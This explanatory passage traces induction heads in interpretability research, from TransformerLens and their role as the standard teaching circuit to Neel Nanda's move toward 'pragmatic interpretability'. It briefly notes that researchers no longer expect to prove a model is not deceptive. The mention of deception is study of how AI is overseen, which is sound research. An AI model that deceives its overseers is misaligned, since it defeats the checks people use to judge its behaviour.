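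Software made such tests easier to run. At the time of the AXRP interview, Nanda was building TransformerLens, a library for recording and editing a model's internal activations. He also wanted someone to write simple scores for the basic kinds of head and publish the results for every head in a range of open models. His chart of induction heads in about 40 models does part of this.

Induction heads also had influence outside interpretability. Olah noted in 2023 that people had begun to cite them in debates about whether neural networks understand anything, apparently because they are a concrete example of a network carrying out an algorithm. Nanda mentioned a paper on a proposed alternative to the transformer, from the S4 line of work, that used induction heads as a significant point of comparison and may have drawn inspiration from them. This somewhat worried him, because his best guess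 at how his research could do harm was that it would help people build more capable models without making them correspondingly safer.

By 2026 induction heads had become the usual teaching example of a circuit. Barez and colleagues name them first when describing how circuit research expanded from vision to language, and use them in three case studies, in their survey's chapters on features, circuits and how models learn. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) introduce circuit analysis with a section headed "The Prototypical Circuit: Induction Heads".

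The three case studies suggest that induction heads have lasted as an example because researchers have studied them through weights, interventions and training. One mechanism can therefore illustrate several methods that would otherwise need separate introductions. But the word "prototypical" can mislead students, because an induction head in a toy model is unusual among known components in having a one-line rule and a mechanism that researchers can read from the weights.

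### Choosing problems by their use

In 2023, Nanda told AXRP that it could be a mistake to be too goal-directed in basic science. He thought much of the field was still working out the basic rules of neural networks, and he expected many results to prove useful in unplanned ways. Still, he found it more compelling to use interpretability to judge whether a particular system was behaving well than to solve general puzzles about deep learning.

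Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has since moved further in that direction. By July 2025 he no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer large models completely or to prove that a model is not deceptive, but he thought partial understanding could still help as one safety tool among several. His team now tends to start from a practical safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method works best, even if it reveals little about the underlying circuit. Barez and colleagues call this approach "pragmatic interpretability" and list it separately from "ambitious interpretability", which still aims at a complete mechanistic account.

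Under the newer approach, induction heads would have been hard to justify as a target in 2021. The researchers had a safety concern about in-context learning, but no safety task on which knowing the circuit would have measurably improved results or could have been compared with simpler methods. A team choosing problems this way might have started with a specific failure, such as a model becoming less reliable over a long conversation, and studied induction heads only if investigating it led to them.
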